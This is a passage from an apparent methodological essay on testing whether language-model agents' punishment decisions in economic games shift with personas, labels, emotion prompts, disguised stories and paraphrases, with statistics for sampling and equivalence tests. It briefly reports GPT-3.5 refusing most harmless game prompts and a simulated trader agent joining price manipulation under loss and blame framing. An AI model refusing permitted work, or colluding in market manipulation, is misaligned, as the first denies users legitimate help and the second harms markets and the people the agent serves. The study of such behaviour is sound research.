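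### Obedience or instability

An agent that punishes when told to be strict, and doesn't when told to be lenient, is following its instructions. This doesn't mean its values are unstable, any more than an actor's are when he plays a villain one day and a saint the next. Anyone who calls the agent's behavior a failure of fairness needs to explain why it should have ignored its instructions. Phelps and Russell go further and argue that a language model has no intrinsic character, only the characters that prompts can call up. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what the model would do without a role, since "helpful assistant" is also a role.

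On the other hand, a standard that changes with any description of the agent is weak. A fairness ideal, as defined here, depends only on payoffs, which a persona does not change. Obedience may excuse the agent, but its sanctioning rate then reflects the persona writer's intentions rather than a commitment of the model's. Manoranjan and Gaikwad make a related point about policy simulations, where whoever writes the personas may determine the result without noticing.

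Both sides have a point, depending on what the agent is for. An agent that simulates a human volunteer is supposed to follow its persona. But an experiment that gives a model someone else's standard of fairness cannot show whether the model brings its own to a game. Phelps and Russell's argument still seems too strong. The short system prompts in *Benevolent Dictators?* barely affected most of the models, so those models have at least a default that small changes of role leave in place.

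Position is a harder case than personality because an agent that punished more often as a judge might have a broader standard of fairness, one that also covers who should correct an unfair split. If so, calling the agent a judge should make it stricter about unfair splits without changing how it treats fair ones.

Neither obedience nor a sense of duty can explain a large response to details that have no bearing on the decision. For example, an agent that sanctions more because it prefers tea to coffee has received no instruction to do so.

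### Separating a role from its motives

An experiment can distinguish these possibilities by adding different descriptions to the same third-party game. The agent is always Player 3, and the rules, payoffs and answer format stay the same.

| Version | Text placed before the rules |
|---|---|
| No persona | None |
| Irrelevant persona | "You grew up near a lake and prefer tea to coffee." |
| Role without motives | "You are the judge in this game." |
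| Role with strict motives | "You are the judge in this game. You care about equal shares and will pay to defend them." |
| Role with lenient motives | "You are the judge in this game. You prefer to keep your money and let others settle their own affairs." |

The role with motives needs a strict version and a lenient version. With only one, we can't tell whether the agent is responding to the particular motives, because any description of a judge with strong views might make it harsher. If the strict motives make the agent harsher and the lenient ones make it more lenient, it is probably following the description.

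Suppose two agents face a 17:13 split and produce these sanctioning rates:

| Version | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50% | 50% |
| Irrelevant persona | 51% | 74% |
| Role without motives | 62% | 71% |
| Role with strict motives | 93% | 77% |
| Role with lenient motives | 12% | 69% |

Agent A changes far more than Agent B, with rates from 12% to 93%, but its behaviour is easier to defend because it ignores the mention of tea and responds to the motives. Agent B becomes about 20 points harsher after reading any description, and it hardly distinguishes the strict judge from the lenient one. Researchers who compared only the strict judge with the agent with no persona would find a change of 43 points in A and 27 in B, and might conclude that B was more stable.

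Agent A's rise from 50% to 62% as a judge without motives has more than one possible explanation. Testing the role with equal splits and generous allocators would help distinguish them, as it does for the word "punish". If the increase appears only when the allocator keeps too much, A may be acting on a view of what judges should do.

Any detail could affect the result, since a model might associate tea with gentleness or the lake with a quiet temperament. The experimenter should write a dozen such descriptions and compare how much the sanctioning rate varies between them with how much it varies between paraphrases of the rules. The roles and motives need several wordings for the same reason, as in Phelps and Russell's experiment. All the descriptions should be about the same length, and none should include a new goal like the one Manoranjan and Gaikwad gave agents without personas.

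To test obedience more directly, the prompt could add after the description: "Use this description only for your writing style. Make the decision you would make without it." An obedient agent should then sanction at roughly the same rate as it does with no persona, under both sets of motives. If the strict judge still sanctions much more often than the lenient one, the motives are affecting the choice despite the instruction. This wouldn't prove that the agent is being careless, since people also find it hard to disregard something they have heard.

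The experimenter can also test whether an agent given a persona is predicting what such a person would do. In a separate conversation, the model would read the strict judge's description and predict that person's choice for each split and cost. If these predictions match the model's own choices as the strict judge, and both differ from its choices with no persona, the agent is probably acting out its idea of a strict judge. Its choices with no persona would then remain the better evidence of any standard of its own.

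## Changing the rest of the instructions

A prompt can steer the agent even if it assigns no persona and gives the sanction a neutral name. For example, the rules may define fairness, or the answer format may require the agent to say how it feels about the division before it decides.

### A definition of fairness in the rules

Liu and colleagues told their agents in the rules that a share of exactly 15 dollars for Player 2 "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other allocations "are not absolutely fair". An agent that took this literally would punish 50 of the 60 splits, or 83%, which is the rate that both DeepSeek models averaged without personas.

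This is only an inference, since an average can match by accident, but for DeepSeek-V3 the agents' reported feelings also give it some support. On a scale from −100 to 100, V3 agents without personas averaged +57 before accepting a split and −23 before punishing one. V3 agents with personas averaged +58 after seeing an equal split, so the splits that agents without personas accepted were probably the equal ones.

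It isn't clear whether people read the same sentences as the agents. Liu and colleagues describe the agents' rules as analogous to the participants' on-screen instructions, which need not mean identical. The agents' rules omit at least one detail. People learned that the first two players had earned the 30 points together on a simple task, which is a reason to share equally. Without that detail, the statement about fairness is the main reason in the rules for preferring 15:15.

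An experimenter could test how much the statement matters by deleting it or by changing the number in it. The table shows which splits two kinds of agent would punish if the cost did not deter them.

| Rules | Agent that follows the statement | Agent with its own preference for equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| A share of 15 may be fair | All except 15:15 | All except 15:15 |
| No statement | No prediction | All except 15:15 |
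| A share of 12 may be fair | All except 18:12 | All except 15:15 |

The overall punishment rate would not distinguish the two agents here, because both would punish five of the six splits under the first and third versions. The experimenter has to look at each split separately. An agent that starts punishing 15:15 when the rules favour a share of 12 is taking its standard from the prompt.

### Asking agents how they feel

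In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, agents rated their feelings twice in each round, once about the division and once about their own choice. Each time, they gave one number for how pleasant the feeling was and another for how intense it was. The same 4,068 agents also played the 60 rounds without rating their feelings. Giving the ratings made every model punish more.

The table gives the increase in the log-odds of punishing, from a regression that also includes the split and the cost. The last column shows how the increase would change the punishment rate of someone who otherwise punished half the time.

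| | Increase in log-odds | A 50% rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 66% |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.70 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.38 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.13 | 99% |

The human figure comes from 76 people who played five rounds without ratings and then ten with them. The divisions they saw also gave the recipient only 10% to 23% of the money, while those the agents saw gave the recipient at least a third, so the comparison between people and models is rough.

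The ranking of the models is uncertain too. This regression assumes that everyone responds to unfairness and cost at the same rate, which is false. In a second regression without that assumption, o3-mini still has the smallest increase, but DeepSeek-V3 replaces GPT-3.5 as the model with the largest.

The second regression also shows that the fairness statement alone can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 punished every unequal split. The rules described 16:14 as "not absolutely fair" whether or not the model had to rate its feelings. With ratings, V3 punished nearly every 16:14 split. Without them, and at an average cost, the coefficients imply that it punished about 1% of 16:14 splits, 21% of 17:13 splits and 91% of 18:12 splits. The statement and the ratings may work together, which is a reason to test all four combinations.

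The feelings ratings changed o3-mini's trade-off between unfairness and cost as well as its overall severity. One extra point of unfairness offset about 3 points of cost without the ratings and about 4.3 with them, which meets the test proposed earlier for a changed standard.

### A feeling or a cue

To check whether any extra question would have the same effect, Liu and colleagues had another 66 people solve sums such as 10 + 40 and click the answers on a grid like the one used for emotions. The sums did not detectably change how often these people punished, and the group that rated emotions punished more than they did. The statistical test for this second comparison appears to treat ten choices by one person as if ten people had made them, so it overstates the certainty. Still, the control makes it less likely that people punished more just because they had something extra to do.

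No agents did the sums, and their two conditions differed in more than the mention of emotion. Without ratings, an agent had to return only "choice = 0" or "choice = 1". With ratings, it returned five numbers on one line, and the two about the division came before the choice, so any negative number it had given the division was already in its context when it chose. People rated the division before they learned the cost of punishing, whereas agents received the division and the cost together.

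The sample answers may also matter. Both prompts show the answer format using an agent that punishes. In the version with ratings, the sample agent also reports feeling bad about the division (−33) and better after punishing (+24). Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for o3-mini and both DeepSeek models, and interpret the improvement as similar to the warm glow people get from helping others. A model that only imitated the sample would also produce this pattern.

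They conclude that the agents' decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state rather than a fixed rule. The evidence against a fixed rule is good, at least for DeepSeek-V3, whose treatment of 16:14 splits depended on whether it rated its feelings. The evidence for an emotional state is weaker. They argue that the link between emotion and punishment can't merely be a pattern inherited from the training text, because they manipulated the ratings. But the manipulation shows only that asking for ratings caused more punishment. Asking could have triggered an inherited pattern, since people who write about their anger at an injustice often go on to write about punishing someone.

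DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained more words associated with anger before decisions to punish than before decisions to accept, with average scores of 8.3 and 4.9. Both explanations predict this difference, so it doesn't show which is right. The simpler one assumes only that the model has learned which words and choices go together, without any emotional state, so it is the better default until an experiment rules it out.

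Such an experiment could keep the five-number format and change what the numbers mean. One group of agents would rate their feelings, another would solve sums, and a third would rate how unusual the division was. If only the first group punished more, the format would not be the cause. A fourth group could rate their feelings only after choosing. If that group did not punish more, the likely cause of the increase would be writing the ratings before the choice. The sample answer should show acceptance half the time, with feelings that don't improve after punishment.

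### Giving the agent an emotion

Researchers can also induce an emotion in a model and see whether its choices change. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this with sadness and disgust in an ultimatum game with pots of $5 to $15. They either put emotional descriptions and short stories in the prompt, or left the prompt alone and added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity as it generated its answer.

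Most of the models rejected unfair offers more often in the sadness and disgust conditions, as people do in similar experiments. But in the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B, the shifts were weaker or went the other way.

As with personas, a model given an emotional prompt may be acting out what it thinks a sad person would do. Tak and colleagues found that primed models often reasoned from the emotion as a premise, and that in a gambling task, a model primed with even mild fear almost never gambled. Changing the model's internal activity avoids this problem. If it raises rejections, the emotional pattern inside the model can affect punishment without any emotional words in the prompt. That gives some support to Liu and colleagues' explanation, although it doesn't show that asking for a rating produces such a pattern.

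The design also leaves out equal offers, so it can't easily show whether sadness made the model stricter about unfairness or more inclined to refuse any offer. Some prompts told the model to maximise its payoff, and the reported rates average over all the wordings.

### Rewordings with small and large effects

Changing the whole setting of a game can make little difference to how models play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* retold its public goods game as a community project, and Llama-3.3-70B still sustained cooperation while o1-mini still tended to defect. Only these two models played this version, and they had been near opposite extremes in the original, where Llama contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20 and o1-mini contributed 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

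The comparison was also about cooperation in general. In the original version, Llama assigned about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, and the story could have doubled that ratio without changing the conclusion that Llama cooperates. The result is good evidence that these two models keep their broad approach in a new setting, but little evidence of how often they punish.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a far larger effect. They asked 82 models to vote for Option A or Option B in an imaginary life-or-death poll, 20 times under each of two wordings. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and 68.8% under the second, or 4.5% and 76.5% excluding refusals and other unusable answers.

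The two wordings are meant to describe the same rules. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B survives only if enough others do the same. Wang and Zhang include a table showing that the outcomes match, but the table fills in things that the prompts leave out:

- The first wording guarantees that the reader will survive by choosing A. The second gives no such guarantee. If A wins, B's voters die, and the reader has to infer that A's voters live.
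- If exactly half choose B, the first wording implies that B's voters survive. The second covers only majorities of more than 50%, so it leaves a tie undefined.
- The first wording has every living human voting. The second refers only to "people".

A careful reader would probably conclude that the rules are the same except in a tie, which hardly matters when the whole human race votes. But the first prompt makes it obvious that A is safe, while the second leaves the reader to work that out and emphasises that everyone survives if B wins. Some models may have chosen B because the second wording made them care more about the group, and others because they missed that A was safe. Asking each model what happens to A's voters when A wins would help separate these explanations.

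The effect also varied widely between model families. The three Mistral models never chose B under the first wording and always did under the second. The three DeepSeek models' rate of choosing B rose only from 25% to 35%.

In *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), the framing comes from another player. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on chats from a real price-fixing case. A trader at another bank, UBS, repeatedly asked it for help in moving the price. The agent traded in the direction UBS wanted 3 times out of 60 (5%) when the requests were neutral, and 20 times out of 60 (33%) when they held it responsible for a loss.

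These requests made factual claims as well as assigning blame. In one, UBS said that both banks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up, and told the agent "you're the one I need to change that". But the agent's own account showed no silver and no profit or loss at the time, so a high price posed no obvious danger to it. An agent that believed the claim would have been responding to new, and apparently false, information about its payoffs.

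Most of the increase under blame seems to come from the mention of a loss. In the other conditions, requests that mentioned a loss without blaming the agent got cooperation 25% of the time, and requests that mentioned a gain got it 10% of the time. Across all the framed requests, mentioning a loss instead of a gain raised cooperation by 15 percentage points. Placing responsibility on the agent raised it by about 8 points, which could be due to chance.

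Margolin also recorded the internal activity that each kind of text produced and added it directly to the model. Over whole episodes, the agent refused all 60 requests when the loss and blame states were added, although it had gone along with 13% when nothing was added. This is the opposite of the effect we would expect if the framed requests worked by putting the model in a particular state. At one saved decision, though, the added states made the agent far more likely to do what UBS asked. These results are a further reason not to infer an emotional state from the effect of emotional text, as Liu and colleagues do.

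None of these three experiments measured costly punishment of unfairness, and they used different models and tasks, so any explanation for the different effect sizes is tentative. Models may handle a new setting well when the prompt still states the consequences, but badly when the rewording changes which consequences are explicit or adds claims about them. Huynh and colleagues' climate game fits this pattern because its models contributed about as much after plain words replaced the language about disaster. This possibility is another reason to state everyone's final earnings in every version of a punishment game.

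### Recognising and disguising a textbook game

A model may also behave the same way under every wording because it has recognised the game. Tak and colleagues suggest this as one reason emotions affected play in their ultimatum game so consistently, since the training text probably includes descriptions of how sad or disgusted people play it. In Cook and colleagues' study, Phi 4 justified its offer in one game by citing research about another.

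Models can sometimes recognize the game from the prompt. The standard prompt in *Corrupted by Reasoning* opens by telling agents that they are in a public goods game, and o1-mini justified contributing nothing as the best way "to free-ride", which is the textbook term. Deleting the name may not be enough to hide the game, because numbered players, a round sum of money, a recipient who can't refuse and an outsider who can pay to intervene together describe the third-party punishment game fairly completely. The community project's small effect could therefore mean that the models have stable preferences, or that they recognized the game despite the story.

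A disguise should change these clues but keep the payoffs the same. The safest way to change the numbers is to multiply them all by the same amount and make each unit worth proportionally less. Adding a constant is unsuitable because it changes the players' relative shares. For example, adding 10 to both sides of a 20:10 split gives 30:20, which looks less unfair.

Here is the earlier debit game with every number multiplied by seven:

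> A library's printing system has given two members a total of 210 free credits and let one of them choose how to share these. That member kept 140 and assigned 70 to the other, who could not change the decision. You are a third member and have 140 credits. You may give up 21 of your credits to remove 63 from the member who chose. Nobody receives the removed credits. If you do this, the member who chose ends with 77 credits, the other member with 70 and you with 119. If you do not, they end with 140 and 70, and you with 140. Seven credits are worth one point.

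Dividing the final figures by seven gives 11, 10 and 17 points with the sanction and 20, 10 and 20 without it, the same as before.

The story must not add a new reason for one person to deserve more, which Cook and colleagues' currency trade did. In the library story, nobody earned the credits and neither member has a better claim to them. But a model might assume one of them has more to print, so the experimenter needs several stories with different settings. If the agent behaves the same way in the library story as in the textbook game, but differently in a story about parking permits, the difference probably comes from the stories.

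The experimenter should also check whether the disguise worked. After the decisions are complete, the experimenter can show the same model the story in a separate conversation and ask it to name any known experiment that the story resembles. This test is strict, because a model may recognise a game when asked even if it didn't recognise it while making its decisions. If a reasoning model's intermediate steps are visible, the experimenter can also search them for terms such as "dictator game" or "altruistic punishment".

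Researchers should then run both the textbook game and the disguised one with "debit" and with "punish". Suppose that changing "debit" to "punish" raises the sanctioning rate by 2 percentage points in the textbook game and by 25 in the disguised library version. Recognition was probably hiding the agent's sensitivity to the word, because the agent already had an answer for the familiar game. A large increase in the textbook game and a small one in the library version would instead suggest that the word was helping the agent to recognise the game, since "punishment" is part of the game's name.

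## Sampling, scoring and analysing the answers

Suppose an agent sanctions in 82 of 100 trials when the prompt says "punish" and in 70 of 100 when it says "debit". The label could have caused the difference, but so could chance, one odd phrasing of the rules, or a scoring program that misread some replies. Whether the experimenter can rule out the other three explanations depends mostly on what they do before collecting any answers.

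### Building the set of prompts

Every later comparison assumes that the payoffs match. In the debit game, the experimenter could choose from ten combinations of five splits (10:20, 15:15, 17:13, 20:10 and 25:5) and two costs, 3 or 6 points, for removing the same 9 points from Player 1.

Combining each of two matched labels with each of three role descriptions (none, an irrelevant persona and a judge) and each of two settings (the textbook game and the library story) gives 12 frames. Each answer then counts towards all three comparisons. This design also shows whether, for example, the word "punish" changes the answers only when the agent has been called a judge.

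Each frame then needs several paraphrases. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires paraphrases to keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same, because otherwise they may measure different things. Using the same 20 paraphrases in every frame helps because each "punish" prompt then has a matching "debit" prompt that differs only in the label.

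Rewording a prompt barely affects some models' behaviour but greatly changes that of others. *Benevolent Dictators?* used ten neutral wordings of the dictator game, with ten answers to each. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout, while the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash kept varied widely with small changes in phrasing. Gemini was also far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

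*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) also reports that minor changes to a prompt often reversed a model's choice, but some of these changes altered more than the wording. In one pair of prompts, a car that swerves to save five pedestrians hits one other person in the first version and two in the second. A model that changes its answer between these versions is responding to the consequences, as it should.

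The options and any letters attached to them also have to rotate, as in the label-free version of the game. Two orders give 12 × 10 × 20 × 2 = 4,800 different prompts.

Rotating the order of the options removes the effect of order from the average, but it can hide an agent that ignores the division. An agent that always picks the first option will sanction exactly 50% of the time under every label, role and setting, so it will look robust. The experimenter should therefore check the rate for each order as well as the average.

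The agents answer comprehension questions about payoffs under every frame before the main run. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that almost none included such questions. Yet Saponara and colleagues found that three of their eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, passed a comprehension test written for human participants less than 23% of the time. They kept these models in the analysis because a model might still respond sensibly to a persona. Failures matter more in a test of wording, especially if they are more common under one label than another, because the label may then have changed the agent's understanding of the game rather than its preferences.

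### Collecting the answers

Each decision should take place in a new conversation. Wang and colleagues found that putting 25 budget decisions into one prompt made the choices of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, less consistent. Earlier decisions can also affect later ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained more negative language after rounds in which it had punished, and more negative language was associated with more punishment. This pattern could also arise without carry-over if some agents were stricter than others, but separate conversations prevent any carry-over between decisions.

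The answer format should stay the same in every frame. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice, all four models' answers changed significantly in about half of the games.

Messing points out that setting the sampling temperature to zero hides a model's uncertainty instead of removing it. A model with a 51% chance of sanctioning under "punish" and a 49% chance under "debit" would then sanction every time under the first label and never under the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

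A better way to remove sampling noise is to read the model's probabilities directly. Saponara and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each option as the first token of its answer. One call then replaces hundreds of repeats, and the experimenter can use the saved calls to test more paraphrases. The method needs access to these probabilities, and it doesn't suit a model that reasons before answering, because its answer depends on reasoning that differs each time.

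Where the model allows it, it is worth running the experiment with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. The model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off, but showed no change until 90% of the advice was harmful when reasoning was on. Kaplan changed the model's training, not the wording of its prompt, so this is only a parallel, but reasoning might hide sensitivity to a label in the same way.

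### Refusals and unreadable answers

Wang and colleagues count an agent's answer as invalid if the model refuses, ignores the required format or breaks a rule of the task, such as choosing a number outside the permitted range. They reviewed 12 published experiments and found the number of invalid answers reported for only 4.

The way these answers are processed can create an effect that isn't there. The program that read Teo's replies recorded zero punishment whenever it could not find a number. If an agent sanctioned 80% of the time under both labels, but the program could read 98% of its replies under "deduct" and only 85% under "punish", the recorded rates would be 78% and 68%. The whole gap would come from the program's failure to read some replies. It might miss more under "punish" because the harsher word prompts the agent to explain itself.

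The recorded amounts are a lower bound on the true ones, as Teo notes, but the difference between two recorded amounts can be larger or smaller than the true difference. False zeros can also distort the slope that measures whom the agents punished, although Teo argues that they do little harm because the slope is a relative measure. If a fifth of the answers became zeros at random, the slope would shrink by about a fifth. If failures were more common under some names than others, the slopes would differ between names even if the agents made the same choices under each.

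Refusals can be even more common. GPT-3.5 refused over 90% of Liu and colleagues' prompts, usually with a stock phrase about being unable to help. A message that cast it as a fictional human participant almost eliminated refusals, but the message also said that the task had no real consequences, which made it a frame. The other models played without this message, so it may explain some of the difference between them and GPT-3.5. Such a message should appear in every version of the prompt or none, and its effect should be tested separately if possible.

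Asking again until the agent complies can also hide how often it refuses. In an experiment described below, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, retried invalid answers up to three times and treated any that were still invalid as missing, which is far better than recording them as zeros. But an agent that refuses 30% of the time would refuse four times in a row in only 0.8% of cases, so few of its refusals would appear as missing answers. A report should therefore state how often the agent refused at the first attempt.

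Refusals may also be a real response to the frame. Some of Eriksson and colleagues' human participants thought it wrong to reduce another player's payoff, and an agent might decline to "punish" anyone for a similar reason. It is therefore safer to record four outcomes (sanction, accept, refusal and unreadable) and check how much the last two could matter. Here is an invented example with 100 trials per label:

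| Label | Sanction | Accept | Refusal or unreadable | Possible sanctioning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Punish" | 72 | 18 | 10 | 72% to 82% |
| "Debit" | 70 | 28 | 2 | 70% to 72% |

Among the usable answers, the rates are 80% and 71%, a gap of about 9 percentage points. The gap could be anywhere from 0 to 12 points, depending on what the agent would have done in the other 12 trials.

A very simple program can score a reply of "3" or "0". Free text needs a judge, often another language model, and the judge can make mistakes. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, each model turned its own open-ended reply into numbers. If a judge is unavoidable, replacing "punish" and "debit" with the same neutral word before scoring stops the label from influencing the judge. A person should also check a sample of replies from every frame.

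### How many answers, and to how many wordings

In the opening example, the sanctioning rates were 82% and 70%. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the 12-point difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.060,

which gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 24 points. The label might have no effect, or it might have a very large one. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes about 550 trials per label.

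Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about a label, however, because they all share the quirks of that prompt. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this. It is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between paraphrases. With *n* answers in total and *m* answers to each paraphrase, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

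If *ρ* is 0.1, ten paraphrases with 55 answers each give as much information as about 86 independent answers (550 / 6.4). The table applies the formula to other designs, with the same sanctioning rates and different paraphrases for each label.

| Paraphrases per label | Answers to each | Total answers | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 550 | 86 | ±12.6 points |
| 10 | 550 | 5,500 | 98 | ±11.8 points |
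| 55 | 10 | 550 | 289 | ±6.9 points |
| 550 | 1 | 550 | 550 | ±5.0 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same ten paraphrases barely increases the effective sample size. It can't exceed 10 / 0.1 = 100, however many answers the experimenter collects.

Using the same paraphrases for both labels makes the estimated difference between them much more precise. A phrasing that makes the agent harsh under "debit" will probably make it harsh under "punish" too, so much of its effect cancels out when the two are compared. If a paraphrase's effects under the two labels correlate at 0.8, ten matched paraphrases with 55 answers each give an interval of about ±7 points instead of ±12.6. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the same kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions.

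Writing hundreds of paraphrases is hard work, but writing three versions of each of four sentences gives 81 possible prompts. Because these prompts share sentences, they count for fewer than 81 separate paraphrases.

The value of 0.1 for *ρ* is invented, and the real one could be much smaller. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test, the wording of the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, and differences between questions accounted for most of the rest. In a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered most. But guessing *ρ* is risky, because ignoring such sources of variance made the usual standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two of Messing's applications. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the largest sources of variance, then spending the budget on those.

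### Ceilings

An experiment needs many more trials to detect the same effect of a label when the sanctioning rate is already close to 100%. A shift of 1 on the logit scale raises the rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. An experiment needs about 66 independent trials per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the first change and about 540 for the second, according to a standard formula included in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models.

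Researchers can use a pilot to find splits that the agent sanctions between roughly 20% and 80% of the time. Some agents have no such split, because they go straight from accepting 15:15 to sanctioning 16:14. Raising the cost of sanctioning may lower the rate. If it doesn't, researchers can learn little from the experiment about how labels affect that agent's treatment of unfair splits, however many trials they run.

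### Showing that a label makes no difference

An equivalence test can support the conclusion that the label has no effect, which a statistically non-significant result does not show by itself. The experimenter decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as those within 5 percentage points in either direction. The two labels count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

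Suppose two agents both sanction 2 percentage points more often under "punish". The first agent's interval runs from −6 to 10, so the difference isn't significant. But this doesn't show that the labels are equivalent, because the true difference could be as large as 10. The second agent's interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the difference is significant but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

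The equivalence margin of 5 percentage points is a judgement. It is fairly strict, at half the smallest effect that Eriksson and colleagues' labels plausibly had on people. It makes sense only when rates are well below 100%, because 95% and 98% differ by less than 5 points but are far apart on the logit scale. If the agent sanctions about 76% of the time under both labels, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 1,250 independent trials per label.

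Kaplan fixed such margins in advance and added two checks that suit this experiment. The first compares two separate samples from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. In the punishment game, the experimenter can run the "debit" prompts twice and compare the results. If the 95% intervals from many such comparisons exclude zero much more than 5% of the time, they are too narrow. The second check introduces a change that should have an effect. Kaplan used harmful training data, and this experiment could use the persona of a judge with strict motives. If even that persona leaves the sanctioning rate unchanged, finding no effect of "punish" is only weak evidence that the word has no effect.

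### Dividing up the variance

A mixed model analyses all the prompts together. It adds three terms to the earlier regression on unfairness and cost:

logit Pr(sanction) = a_f + b_f·u − c_f·k + d·o + w_p + v_pf

The variable *o* records whether the prompt lists the sanction first, and *d* is the effect of that order. w_p is how much harsher or milder paraphrase *p* makes the agent in every frame, and v_pf is any further shift that the paraphrase causes in frame *f* alone. Both are random effects, so the model treats the paraphrases as a sample from a larger set and estimates how widely their effects vary. If v_pf varies a lot, the effect of "punish" depends heavily on the sentences around it.

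The experimenter has to decide which factors to treat as random and which as fixed. Messing treats questions and prompt variants as random because researchers want to generalise to others like them. He treats the model and the temperature as fixed because researchers choose those deliberately. The label is fixed if the claim is about the word "punish", and random if it is about blaming language in general.

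*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models of this kind for AI evaluation in general. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the work in *New Report*, which distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. The same distinction explains why the 550 answers to ten paraphrases in the example give an interval of about ±5 points for those ten wordings alone but ±12.6 points for other wordings like them.

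The variance also shows what the agent responds to. The table divides the variance of a single answer into four parts for two invented agents that both sanction half the time overall.

| Source | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 64% | 16% |
| Frame | 1% | 25% |
| Paraphrase | 1% | 1% |
| Sampling | 34% | 58% |

Agent A punishes about 90% of the unfair splits and 10% of the fair ones, and the label moves its rate by 5 points either way. For Agent B, the fairness of the split moves the rate by 20 points either way and the label moves it by 25, so the label matters more than fairness. Both agents' rates vary equally little across paraphrases, so B's response to the label isn't just general sensitivity to phrasing.

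These shares depend on the experiment's design, so they are comparable only between agents that faced the same prompts. For example, adding a 29:1 split would probably raise the share due to payoffs even if the agent did not change. The table also has no row for interactions, such as a label that makes an agent stricter only about unfair splits.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

To tell a change in preferences from more erratic answers, the experimenter can use a model that Abels and colleagues built, which estimates preferences and decision errors together. For a single decision between two options, it becomes

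Pr(sanction) = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + exp(−*βV*)) + *ε*/2.

*V* is how much more the agent values the outcome of sanctioning than the outcome of accepting. The precision, *β*, is how reliably it picks the option it values more. The lapse rate, *ε*, is how often it ignores the payoffs and picks at random.

In the punishment game, *V* = *A* + *ru* − *k*, where *r* converts unfairness into points of cost and *A* is a general tendency to punish. Measuring *V* in points of cost fixes its scale, because only the product of *β* and *V* can be estimated from choices.

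The next table shows why the errors matter, using a hypothetical agent that sanctions 1% of equal splits under "debit" and 11% under "punish". Three different changes could produce the 11% figure, although it looks like a sign of textual association.

| | 15:15 | 20:10 | 25:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Debit" | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| "Punish", stronger leaning towards sanctions | 11% | 99.9% | 100% |
| "Punish", lower precision | 11% | 89% | 99.8% |
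| "Punish", 20% lapses | 11% | 89% | 90% |

Only the first change affects the agent's preferences. With lower precision or more lapses, the agent sanctions more equal splits but fewer 20:10 splits, because errors pull both rates towards 50%. The 25:5 split separates the two kinds of error, because an imprecise agent still gets this easy decision right, while an agent that lapses gets it wrong as often as any other decision. Extreme splits are therefore worth including, even though they are useless for detecting a small effect of the label.

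The experimenter fits the model twice. The first version lets only *β* and *ε* differ between frames, and the second also lets *A* and *r* differ. If the second version better predicts answers to paraphrases left out of both fits, the frame probably changed the agent's preferences. All answers to a given paraphrase must be used either for fitting or for testing, because splitting them between the two would make the test too easy. Abels and colleagues followed a similar rule for their scenarios.

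Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games about shared resources to test the approach. In each game, the models played 100 scenarios ten times and another 400 once. The repeats helped to estimate errors, and the variety of scenarios helped to estimate preferences. Estimating errors and preferences together gave better predictions of new choices than assuming almost error-free play.

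They also found that all three models gave another player's payoff about as much weight as their own in standard one-off tests, but almost none in the games. So an agent's preferences in a one-off punishment game may not carry over to longer interactions.

Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and persona, so they don't know how much their estimates depend on phrasing. They also warn that more than one way of separating preferences from errors may fit the data. If a model in which the frame changes preferences predicts about as well as one in which it changes errors, the experiment has not shown which of the two the frame changed.

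### What to report, and when to call an agent robust

Readers can check a result only if the report contains:

- every prompt in full, with the model version, the date, the temperature and whether reasoning was on
- the number of paraphrases and the number of answers to each
- counts of sanctions, acceptances, refusals and unreadable answers at the first attempt, for every frame
- comprehension scores for every frame, and sanctioning rates for each option order
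- sanctioning rates for every combination of split and cost under every frame, including equal splits
- the equivalence margin, with evidence that the experimenter chose it before seeing the data
- intervals that allow for differences between paraphrases

The experimenter can then reach one of three verdicts.

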